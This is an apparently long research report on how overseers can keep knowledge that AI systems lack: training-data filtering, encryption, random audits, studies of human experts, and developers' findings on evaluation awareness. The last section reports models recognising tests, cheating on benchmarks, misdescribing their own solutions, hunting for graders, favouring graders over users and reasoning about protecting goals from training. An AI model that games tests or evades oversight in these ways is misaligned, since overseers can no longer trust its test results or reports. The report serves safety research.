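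Authors can ask developers not to train on a document by including a canary string, which is a distinctive run of characters. But developers have to look for the string, and everyone who discusses the document elsewhere has to include it too. Authors could instead choose not to publish. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends sharing new ideas about how AI might go wrong only with people well placed to act on them. It acknowledges that researchers outside the major laboratories would then know less about the risks, and that the laboratories would miss what they could learn from public discussion.

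### What happened when researchers filtered other subjects

The main filtering experiments concern dangerous or medical knowledge, not knowledge about oversight. In *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted relearning the knowledge through further training, even with 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could use the information when it appeared in their context, for example through a search tool.

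In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a small language model to score training documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But that advantage was small even without filtering. If the model guessed whenever it couldn't answer a question, it could answer about 12% of the questions without the filter and 8% with it.

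Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well on test documents and then fail on real training data. A larger, more expensive classifier was the best at recognising model-written harmful documents. But when they added it as a second step in filtering real training data, the model trained on that data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect the real documents were too different from the model-written ones.

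Removing whole documents can also leave unwanted knowledge behind, because a model can learn from fragments in the documents that remain. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tested the removal of individual tokens. The study used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

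The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Both methods worked better as models got larger. A poor classifier could still be effective if Rathi and Radford set it to remove more text, though the model then lost some harmless knowledge too.

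The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which suggests that a model may not need much knowledge of a subject to learn how to handle it. If the same is true of oversight, developers could train a model to accept correction without telling it much about how they check its behaviour.

### Why oversight is harder to hide than medicine

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning facts it can't deduce, but it might still infer some knowledge of oversight from its situation. Similarly, a student who has never heard of exams might work out what is going on in a silent hall with rows of desks. Models recognise tests partly from implausible details and unusually high stakes, and filtering would leave these clues in place. Overseers can remove some of them by building tests from real traffic.

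Developers also reveal their methods to a model when they use them to train it. Even if they delete every description of a training environment, the model still has to act in that environment repeatedly, and is rewarded for whatever scores well there. Filtering might weaken the internal signal of testing that Heidari and colleagues found after the initial training on text, but it would not directly affect what later training as an assistant adds.

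A fact is also harder to hide if it is widely discussed. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the documents that mention a certain safety test. If the test is famous and appears in 100,000 documents, 1,000 get through, but if it is obscure and appears in 500, only five do. Berglund and colleagues' models needed many paraphrases of a fact before they could use it, so the obscure test might stay hidden while the famous one would not. This comparison is rough, because those models were trained on the paraphrases in concentrated form and newer models may need fewer. A filter for real training data must also work in many languages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises this difficulty and notes that such experiments are slow and expensive.

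Knowledge may also leak when a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, a common method called distillation. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, cite evidence that traits such as political censorship can pass from one model to another even after researchers remove the examples that obviously display them. This evidence concerns traits rather than facts about oversight, but it is a reason not to assume that a model trained on filtered answers lacks what its teacher knew.

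Finally, a model with web search can look up what its training left out, as the *Deep Ignorance* result suggests. Filtering is therefore most promising for arbitrary, unpublished details, such as which of several possible cases a safety team will use next month. A model can't infer these details from general knowledge or find them through web search, but they still have to be stored somewhere.

### Secrets stored on computers

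The safety team will probably keep its secrets on a computer protected by access controls. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. This was easier than a real intrusion would be, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. Still, an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. Overseers should therefore not rely on an ordinary company network to keep a secret from a disloyal AI that can reach the network.

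Intruders often don't need to break the encryption itself. The cryptography blog cr.yp.to (2026) points out that many security failures come from software faults that don't appear in a cipher's specification. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites an IBM finding that human error causes most data breaches. The PocketOS agent needed only a credential left in an unrelated file.

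### Are the ciphers themselves still safe?

Encryption should protect a file even from an intruder who has copied it. Without the key, the intruder would have to solve a mathematical problem that takes impossibly long by any known method. AI systems are now finding better methods for some such problems.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-discovered attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody had deployed. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack roughly halved HAWK's security in bits, where each bit doubles an attacker's work. In November Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used cipher. Keys of this length are a legacy of older systems. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits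 or more remain secure.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October was more surprising but has less direct bearing on stored secrets. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a certain logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. A cipher's safety depends on how long a particular problem takes at the size people use, so a method that is faster in principle may make no practical difference. Researchers have since used the refutation to find attacks on some structured lattices, mathematical objects that underlie the newest ciphers. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

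The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts, wrote the assessment after Anthropic's AI found a new way for a future quantum computer to attack structured lattices. Two current standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such lattices to withstand quantum computers. CIRG concludes that the new attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The new attack outperforms the older ones only at sizes much larger than anyone uses, though CIRG expects researchers to improve it soon.

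Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use these standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in hurriedly replacing keys is the greater risk. In the days before Anthropic published, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claim. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the rumours were false.

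The public evidence on current ciphers is therefore fairly reassuring, but it may be incomplete. On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not say which ciphers were affected, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain are keeping quiet. An AI company's research system may have better information about which ciphers are weak than the overseers who depend on them. CIRG also wants AI companies to publish their failed attacks, including which ciphers resisted and how much effort each attempt took. A cipher that has survived a serious attack by a strong AI deserves more trust than one that no AI has tried to break.

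How long a secret has to last also matters. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of unlocking it later, as Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. This is a serious concern for medical records or private letters, which someone may want to keep secret for decades, but it hardly affects an overseer hiding next month's test questions, which will be worthless by the time anyone unlocks them.

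Encryption also does not protect the secret while it is in use, because an overseer has to decrypt the questions before a model can answer them. If the developer logs the session, a later model may train on those questions.

### Secrets nobody records and choices nobody has made

Suppose two overseers agree, on a walk without their phones, that a certain odd phrase in an email will mean "stop everything". An AI system can't find the agreement by searching files or breaking ciphers. Such secrets have to be small, since people can remember a phrase but not a thousand test questions with their answers. They also tend to become easier to discover with use. Once one overseer has sent the phrase and the other has shut something down, an AI that can read the email may guess what it meant.

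An overseer can avoid even this problem by choosing at random at the last moment, because the AI cannot discover a choice that has not yet been made. The overseer who checked an AI's reports against the 5% of cases she already knew about was much less likely to catch any of its 50 lies if the AI could recognise most of those cases. If she instead waits for the AI's report and then investigates a random 5% of the cases, she has a 92% chance of catching at least one lie, however well the AI knows her.

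This works only if she can find out the truth about whichever case the dice land on, which may take far more effort than checking what she happens to know. The AI must also be unable to change its report after the roll. She should use real dice, or a random-number generator the AI can't read or alter, because people who try to choose at random in their heads tend to follow patterns that a model could learn.

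But the AI can still know the odds. If a single lie is all it needs, it has a 95% chance of going undetected, and she would have to check 92% of the cases to catch that lie with 92% probability. Random checks are much better at exposing repeated misconduct than at preventing one disastrous act. They also give a loyal AI no informational reason to ask for sign-off, since a random draw contains no information about whether Crane's customer needs last year's bookings.

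## Field data: do human experts still know things the data omit?

Most of what overseers know and AI systems don't was never recorded, rather than deliberately hidden. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula that uses a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg, and no sensible person would stick with the formula. Crane's phone call was a "broken leg" in this sense, a rare fact that the formula doesn't include and that overturns an otherwise good prediction.

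Meehl is better known for arguing that simple formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. That is consistent with his broken-leg example, in which an expert knows a fact the formula omits, because the same expert may still judge everything else poorly. Researchers can use records from hospitals and universities to check whether experts' decisions contain information that the data lack.

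### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

The obvious check is to see whether the expert or the algorithm is right more often. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a simple model to explain why this doesn't work. An outcome *Y* is the sum of two influences and some random noise:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

The algorithm has access only to *X*, which is in the data, and uses it well. The expert observes both *X* and *U* but notices only whether each is above or below average.

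Suppose hospital stays average 10 days. Patients with severe cases stay 5 days longer, and those with mild cases stay 5 days less. Patients with nobody at home to help stay 1 day longer, and those with help stay 1 day less. The records show severity but not whether the patient has help at home. One doctor knows both factors and another knows only severity, and each adjusts the average by one day for each factor they know.

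| Patient | Actual stay | Algorithm | Doctor who knows both | Doctor who knows only severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, no help | 16 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Severe, help | 14 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Mild, no help | 6 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Mild, help | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The algorithm is always off by 1 day, and both doctors are off by 4 days on average. But the doctor who knows about patients' homes could still improve the algorithm's predictions. Among severe cases, she predicts a stay two days longer for exactly the patients who do stay two days longer. A hospital that combined her predictions with its severity records could predict every stay perfectly, while the other doctor's predictions would add nothing. Comparing the two doctors' average errors would not reveal this difference.

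### Comparing cases that look the same

Alur and colleagues' test instead asks whether an expert can distinguish cases that look identical in the data. The null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction is independent of the outcome given the recorded data. This resembles the condition for a redundant observation in the off-switch game, but it concerns only the part of the expert's knowledge that affects her prediction. The test has five steps:

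1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Add up the expert's errors on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are. Then add up the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for instance 1,000.
5. Count how often the swapped predictions had fewer errors than the real ones, breaking ties at random.

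If the expert knows nothing relevant beyond the data, swapping predictions should make them better as often as worse. The share of repetitions in which the swapped predictions did better is therefore approximately a p-value, the probability that an expert with no such knowledge would do this well by luck.

Suppose a doctor has seen 100 pairs of patients with matching records. In 94 pairs, swapping her two decisions would change nothing, because she made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. In each of the other six, she admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one needed hospital care. She admitted the right one five times. If she were guessing, she would get all six right with probability 1/64 and exactly five with probability 6/64. Counting only half the probability of exactly five, since that ties her actual score, gives 1/64 + 3/64, or about 6%,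 which is suggestive but above the usual 5% cut-off. If she were right in 12 pairs out of 13, the same calculation would give about 0.1%.

### Doctors in emergency departments

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. Guidelines recommend using the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a risk score that combines nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were back in hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition.

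| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients in need who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's decision | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors easily passed the test of whether they used information beyond the nine facts (p < 0.001). Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine, 44 pairs were informative, meaning that the doctors admitted only one of the two patients and only one needed a bed. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. Accuracy alone would suggest that the doctors were replaceable, because a threshold of 2 would have sent home many more people who didn't need a bed, while missing about two more in every hundred who did.

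The doctors' extra information made only a small difference to their decisions. Random choices would have been right in about 22 of the 44 informative pairs. Each wrong pair contains two errors, so the doctors made about 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients than random choices would have, a gain of 2 percentage points in accuracy. They might have used their extra information more if they had not admitted nearly everyone.

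The admission decision itself may explain part of the result. A patient in hospital can receive urgent treatment, and is then counted as having needed admission, while a patient sent home receives it only after coming back. This could link admission to the outcome even if the doctors knew nothing extra. Alur and colleagues think the problem is limited, because they could see who was readmitted and because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment.

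A more important limitation for forecasting is that the score uses only nine facts. It leaves out blood thinners, for instance, which can make bleeding worse. A doctor can ask about them, and some patients' records don't list them, but an AI system that read the rest of the file would often find them there. The test shows that the doctors knew things the score leaves out, but it doesn't show that those things were missing from the file.

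### College advisers

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to student advising at Georgia State University, where software flags students at risk and advisers meet them and decide what to do. In a randomised trial that began in 2016, five specially trained advisers logged their meetings and recorded which of 20 actions they had taken, such as correcting a student's schedule. After excluding students with missing data, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They paired students who looked similar when they enrolled, then checked whether each action predicted a high grade average that term or enrolment in the next.

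Five of the 20 actions did, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 after correcting for multiple tests. These five made up two-thirds of all the actions advisers took. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that two-thirds of actions were potentially "expertly targeted", meaning that an adviser used information the algorithm lacked to choose an action that would help that particular student.

The qualifier "potentially" is needed because Schechtman and colleagues prove that such data alone cannot establish expert targeting when an action may affect the outcome. If help with planning a degree raises everyone's grades, it will predict good grades even if advisers give it at random. Three of the five actions predicted *worse* outcomes, which could mean that advisers had noticed students in trouble or that the actions did harm. Students who ask for help with next term's schedule probably intend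 to come back whatever the adviser tells them.

The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes, which contain examples of local knowledge that ordinary enrolment data would omit. One student had a health condition and needed classes close together to avoid long walks. Another was staying with friends and family because the student's mother was still looking for somewhere to live.

But many of the reasons in the notes were less private. Of the 166 reasons advisers gave for telling a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, typically that the student had missed an appointment or never booked one, which booking software could detect. The recorded data in the test also stopped at enrolment, so an adviser who had only looked up last term's grades might seem to have special insight. A language model could even read about the health condition, since the adviser typed it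 into a log.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Radiology allows a more direct measurement, because researchers can control what the expert sees. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed the cases of 324 past patients. They all saw the chest X-rays, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI had never received. Clinical history can resolve ambiguities in an X-ray. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and more likely to be cancer otherwise.

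Five experienced chest radiologists provided the standard of comparison. On average, participants' probability estimates differed from it by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the history reduced the difference by 4.0%, or roughly 0.01, a small but statistically significant gain. However, the five experts had seen the history too, so participants may have moved closer to them partly because both groups had read the same notes.

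The AI, with an AUROC of 0.85, did better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its prediction with the estimate of a radiologist who had seen the history raised the AUROC to 0.88, so the radiologists had something to add. But what they added may already have been in the notes the hospital had on file. The obstacle to training an AI on those notes was that someone had to remove identifying details by hand to comply with privacy law. Overseers could lose this advantage as soon as a hospital lets an AI system read the notes.

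Experts can also notice something in the recorded data that algorithms miss. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extends the earlier test from cases with identical data to cases that a chosen set of algorithms cannot tell apart. The paper applies the test to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. Three radiologists did no better than the algorithms overall. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for 148 patients, and the radiologists cleared between 19% and 48% of those who were in fact negative.

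Alur and colleagues describe this as radiologists outperforming every algorithm on 30% of patients. They use a kind of correlation that gives an algorithm a score of zero if it gives everyone the same answer. The radiologists look less impressive when we count correct answers. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms, which called every patient positive, were right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. Their opinions were still informative: 28% of all the patients were negative, compared with 51% of those the first radiologist called negative. Whether that is worth acting on depends on the relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm.

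These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from how they interpreted it, and a better algorithm might remove that advantage. The same may be true of another example in the paper, in which people looked at group photos and guessed whether the group had solved an escape-room puzzle. A model was right 72% of the time and the best group of people 67%, but people's guesses still added information to the model's. The model had received only 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people in it, whereas a current model could look at the photo itself.

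### Does the advantage shrink as records grow?

These four studies compare people with algorithms that had nine facts, enrolment data, a single image or a list of features. A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study that applied such a test to a language model reading full notes, images or conversation transcripts, though one may exist. None of the four studies measures how experts' advantage changes as an organisation records more information.

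The experts' advantage would probably shrink with more data, since much of their extra information was already on file somewhere. But more data can also make private knowledge more useful. Suppose a drug helps people with one version of a gene and does equal harm to people with the other, and the two versions are equally common. Only the doctor knows who is actually taking the drug. While nobody tests for the gene, her knowledge doesn't help predict who will recover, because the benefits and harms cancel out. Once the hospital adds genetic tests to its records, her knowledge does help, because the records show which patients the drug would benefit and which it would harm.

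To settle the question, a study could follow one hospital for several years. After examining a patient, each doctor would write down a risk estimate before seeing the language model's. The model would base its estimate on everything on file at that moment. A colleague who had not seen either estimate would choose the treatment, so the estimates could not affect the outcome.

No two patients have identical notes, so the researchers could not pair them in the usual way. But Alur and colleagues point out that the test can use an algorithm's prediction as the recorded data, so the researchers could pair patients to whom the model gave the same risk. If the doctor can still tell them apart, either she knows something that isn't in the file or the file contains information that the model failed to use properly. A second doctor who reads the file without meeting the patient could help distinguish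 these explanations. If the second doctor does equally well, the information was probably in the file.

The researchers should also run the test with and without the doctor's own notes. A note such as "looks worse than her numbers" gives the model the doctor's knowledge, so the test might find no human advantage even though the model depended on the doctor for that knowledge. The researchers could then repeat the analysis with increasing amounts of the record, from a few test results to audio of the consultation, to see where the doctor's advantage disappears. Comparing recently trained doctors with older ones would help show whether people are also learning less.

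If doctors' success rate in informative pairs fell from 95% to 60%, the study would need about 150 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting any advantage, or about 7,000 patients at the rate seen in the emergency departments. A smaller study could easily miss the remaining advantage and give the false impression that the doctors' private knowledge had gone.

### Having information and using it to overrule a machine

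Even a clear positive result would show only that doctors have unrecorded information, not that a hospital should let them overrule the model. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions to it, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

An overseer can lose the benefit of her private knowledge by also overriding the model on hunches. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and the overseer's private knowledge lets her identify 30 of its 100 mistakes. If she overrides only those, 930 decisions are right. But the model is right in about 93% of the remaining cases, so each override based only on a hunch will probably turn a correct decision into a mistake. About 35 such overrides would cancel the 30-decision gain.

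Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and reduced accuracy when it gave an intermediate one. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment and counting the evidence in the X-ray twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. They conclude that unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction.

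This complicates sign-off, because an overseer normally sees the system's proposal before judging it. A hospital could instead ask the radiologist for her estimate first and have software combine it with the AI's. This would preserve the information that only she has without relying on her to weigh the two estimates correctly. But a radiologist who knows that software will adjust her estimate might exaggerate it to get the decision she wants. Agarwal and colleagues leave that possibility for future work.

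## Developers' reports: what models work out during testing and use

AI developers can study their own models more closely than researchers can study doctors through hospital records, which show what doctors decided but rarely what they knew. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, inspect its activations, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real conversations. Their reports also cover newer models than most laboratory studies do. But developers sell the models they report on, and they choose which measurements to publish.

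### What the percentages count

Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Developers and outside testers have since published many figures for evaluation awareness, but most of these figures measure different things.

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, range from 11% to 58%. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives 58%, compared with 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Souly and colleagues reported unprompted mentions at rates of 26.5% and 36.3%. The UK AI Security Institute later gave 11.4% in a statement printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

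Counting rules alone can produce large differences in scores. The tool that Souly and colleagues used can rewind a conversation when a model mentions a test and try another approach. Suppose a conversation has three branches and the model mentions a test only in one the tool abandoned. The conversation scores 1 if any mention counts, 0 if only the last branch counts, and 0.33 if the researchers average over branches.

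Comparisons between models are safer when one team applies one measure to all of them, as the Institute did:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the test from a pair (guessing gives 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Judged by the top row alone, Opus 4.6 would seem the least aware of the three, although it was the best at recognising tests.

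Apollo Research, by contrast, observed high levels of verbalised awareness of being tested when it ran its own scenarios on early versions of Opus 4.6, which it received in late January 2026. It found no egregious misbehaviour, but thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It gave no formal assessment because those experiments would have taken a long time.

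Meta's figures for Muse Spark also varied with the test. The model verbalised awareness of being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. It may have read about the public benchmarks in training, or Meta's own tests may look less like tests. Unpublished tests could therefore preserve more of a tester's advantage, though a model's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. That score comes from a different evaluation, so it does not show that Kimi is more aware than Muse Spark.

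The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, count a transcript only if the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores 6 or more. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

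The 43% excludes any transcript in which Mythos recognised the test and carried on regardless, so the model may recognise far more tests than that. cheema also complains that Anthropic estimates neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour. Without knowing the direction, an overseer can't tell which way to correct the audit results for evaluation awareness. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

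OpenAI has published the clearest illustration of how much the choice of measure matters. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied three measures to one model, GPT-5.2:

| Source of transcripts | Another copy, when asked, called it a test | Model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Model reasoned about grading or oversight |
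|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating to get a better score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| A public coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| A mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

These tests were far easier to recognise than the transcripts in *EvalDetectBench*. According to Williams and colleagues, the copy mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

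If one interaction in 100 were a test of this kind, only about 16% of GPT-5.2's flags would be correct. But a disloyal model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could still misbehave in the 95% of real conversations it didn't suspect, with very little risk of misbehaving in a test. This somewhat overstates the danger, because the copy read whole transcripts.

### Knowing that it is a test and knowing what the test rewards

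Two findings from November 2026 seem to disagree about what happens when a model learns that it is in a test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six succeeded less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. If the models behaved well only when they thought someone was checking, one would expect them to do better in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it the test's objective made a large one, and a false objective shifted performance in the opposite direction from the true one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

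An independent tester, peralice (2026), reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs when given an obvious opportunity. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

Both findings can be right, because the added line tells the model that the benchmark measures behaviour as well as that it is in a test. If the task has an obvious shortcut, a capable model can infer that the behaviour being measured is cheating. An agent in one of OpenAI's tests might know that it is being evaluated and still be unsure whether to respect a warning or ignore it to finish the job. Suppose such an agent normally succeeds 60% of the time. Once told that it is in a test, it might guess the objective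 correctly in half its runs and succeed in 80% of those, then guess wrongly in the other half and succeed in 40%. Its average would still be 60%.

On this account, Fable 5.1 read the same line but did not draw the inference, or did not act on it. The two studies also used different models and tasks, which may explain some or all of the disagreement. peralice calls the result very tentative. It covers one environment, which peralice picked because it had been the most informative in earlier work.

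Fable 5.2's low rate of cheating may also overstate its honesty. Across peralice's whole benchmark, it cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But in some runs that peralice had first attributed to grader errors, Fable had misdescribed what its own solution did. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task that nobody had designed as a trap. The model may therefore have become better at spotting traps without becoming much more honest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so it is not surprising that Anthropic found test awareness affecting so many of Mythos's choices.

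If this explanation is right, overseers lose more when a model works out what a test rewards than when it only recognises that it is being tested. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites similar results, in which models underperformed on tests that seemed to be about safety and did better on those that seemed to be about capability.

### Models that reason about their graders

A model can try to work out what a test rewards. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines this reasoning in OpenAI's o3 and, too, calls it metagaming. The reasoning concerns feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes. For example, a model asked to fix some code may reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

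One stage of o3's training rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in general also increased, on both capability and alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

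The model seemed to think about oversight when it had a reason to. In one test, it learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it, and signs of evaluation awareness became more common as training went on. This did not happen in a version where a *low* score would stop deployment.

o3's guesses about its tests were often poor. As training progressed, it considered a wider range of ideas about what a test might reward, but in the test where the researchers tracked this, its rate of misbehaviour ended about where it began. A later model, GPT-5, tended to attribute tests to "Redwood", apparently after the safety group Redwood Research, regardless of who wrote them. Even when the models knew that somebody was probably grading the tests, overseers still knew things about these tests that the models did not.

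Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that o3 increasingly searched its environment for the grader it assumed was there. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that identified the benchmark it was taking and found the answers.

Metagaming becomes more worrying if a model starts to put the grader's wishes above everyone else's. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, in which the model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research reports that its joint work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as this kind of training proceeds.

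Some models also reason about how training will change them. Cam Tice, who wants developers to filter information about how training works from training text, cites Apollo Research's finding that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 reasoned this way spontaneously. Apollo thought the model was protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect bad goals. Tice also cites Mythos 5.2 reasoning in detail about how a particular training algorithm reinforces behaviour. Developers have published how such algorithms generally work, so they have little informational advantage over models on that subject. They know which behaviours a particular training run rewards, but the run itself gives the model evidence about that.

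Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled from real use. None of those replies showed that the model had identified the setting as real use.

### Replaying real conversations

Overseers can try to regain their advantage by making tests as hard as possible to tell from real use. Williams and colleagues developed OpenAI's most direct attempt, called Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026. It has five steps:

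1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a grading model to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

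When asked, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of its own simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 99% or more of conventional tests. By this measure, the simulations are much more realistic than conventional tests, but similar rates don't prove that a model can't tell simulated conversations from real ones. It could flag about 5% of each and still do better than chance at telling them apart when shown both side by side.

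The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In 12 of them, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour, did so in seven.

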